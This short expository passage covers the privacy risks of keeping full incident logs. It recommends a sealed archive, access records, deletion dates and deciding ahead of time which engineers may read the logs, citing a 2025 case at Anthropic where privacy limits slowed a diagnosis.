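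Saving everything also raises a privacy problem because the logs may contain medical details or private conversations. The operator can store them in a sealed archive, record who opens it and set a date for deleting whatever investigators no longer need. Privacy limits slowed the diagnosis at Anthropic in 2025, so the operator should decide before an incident which engineers may read the logs.
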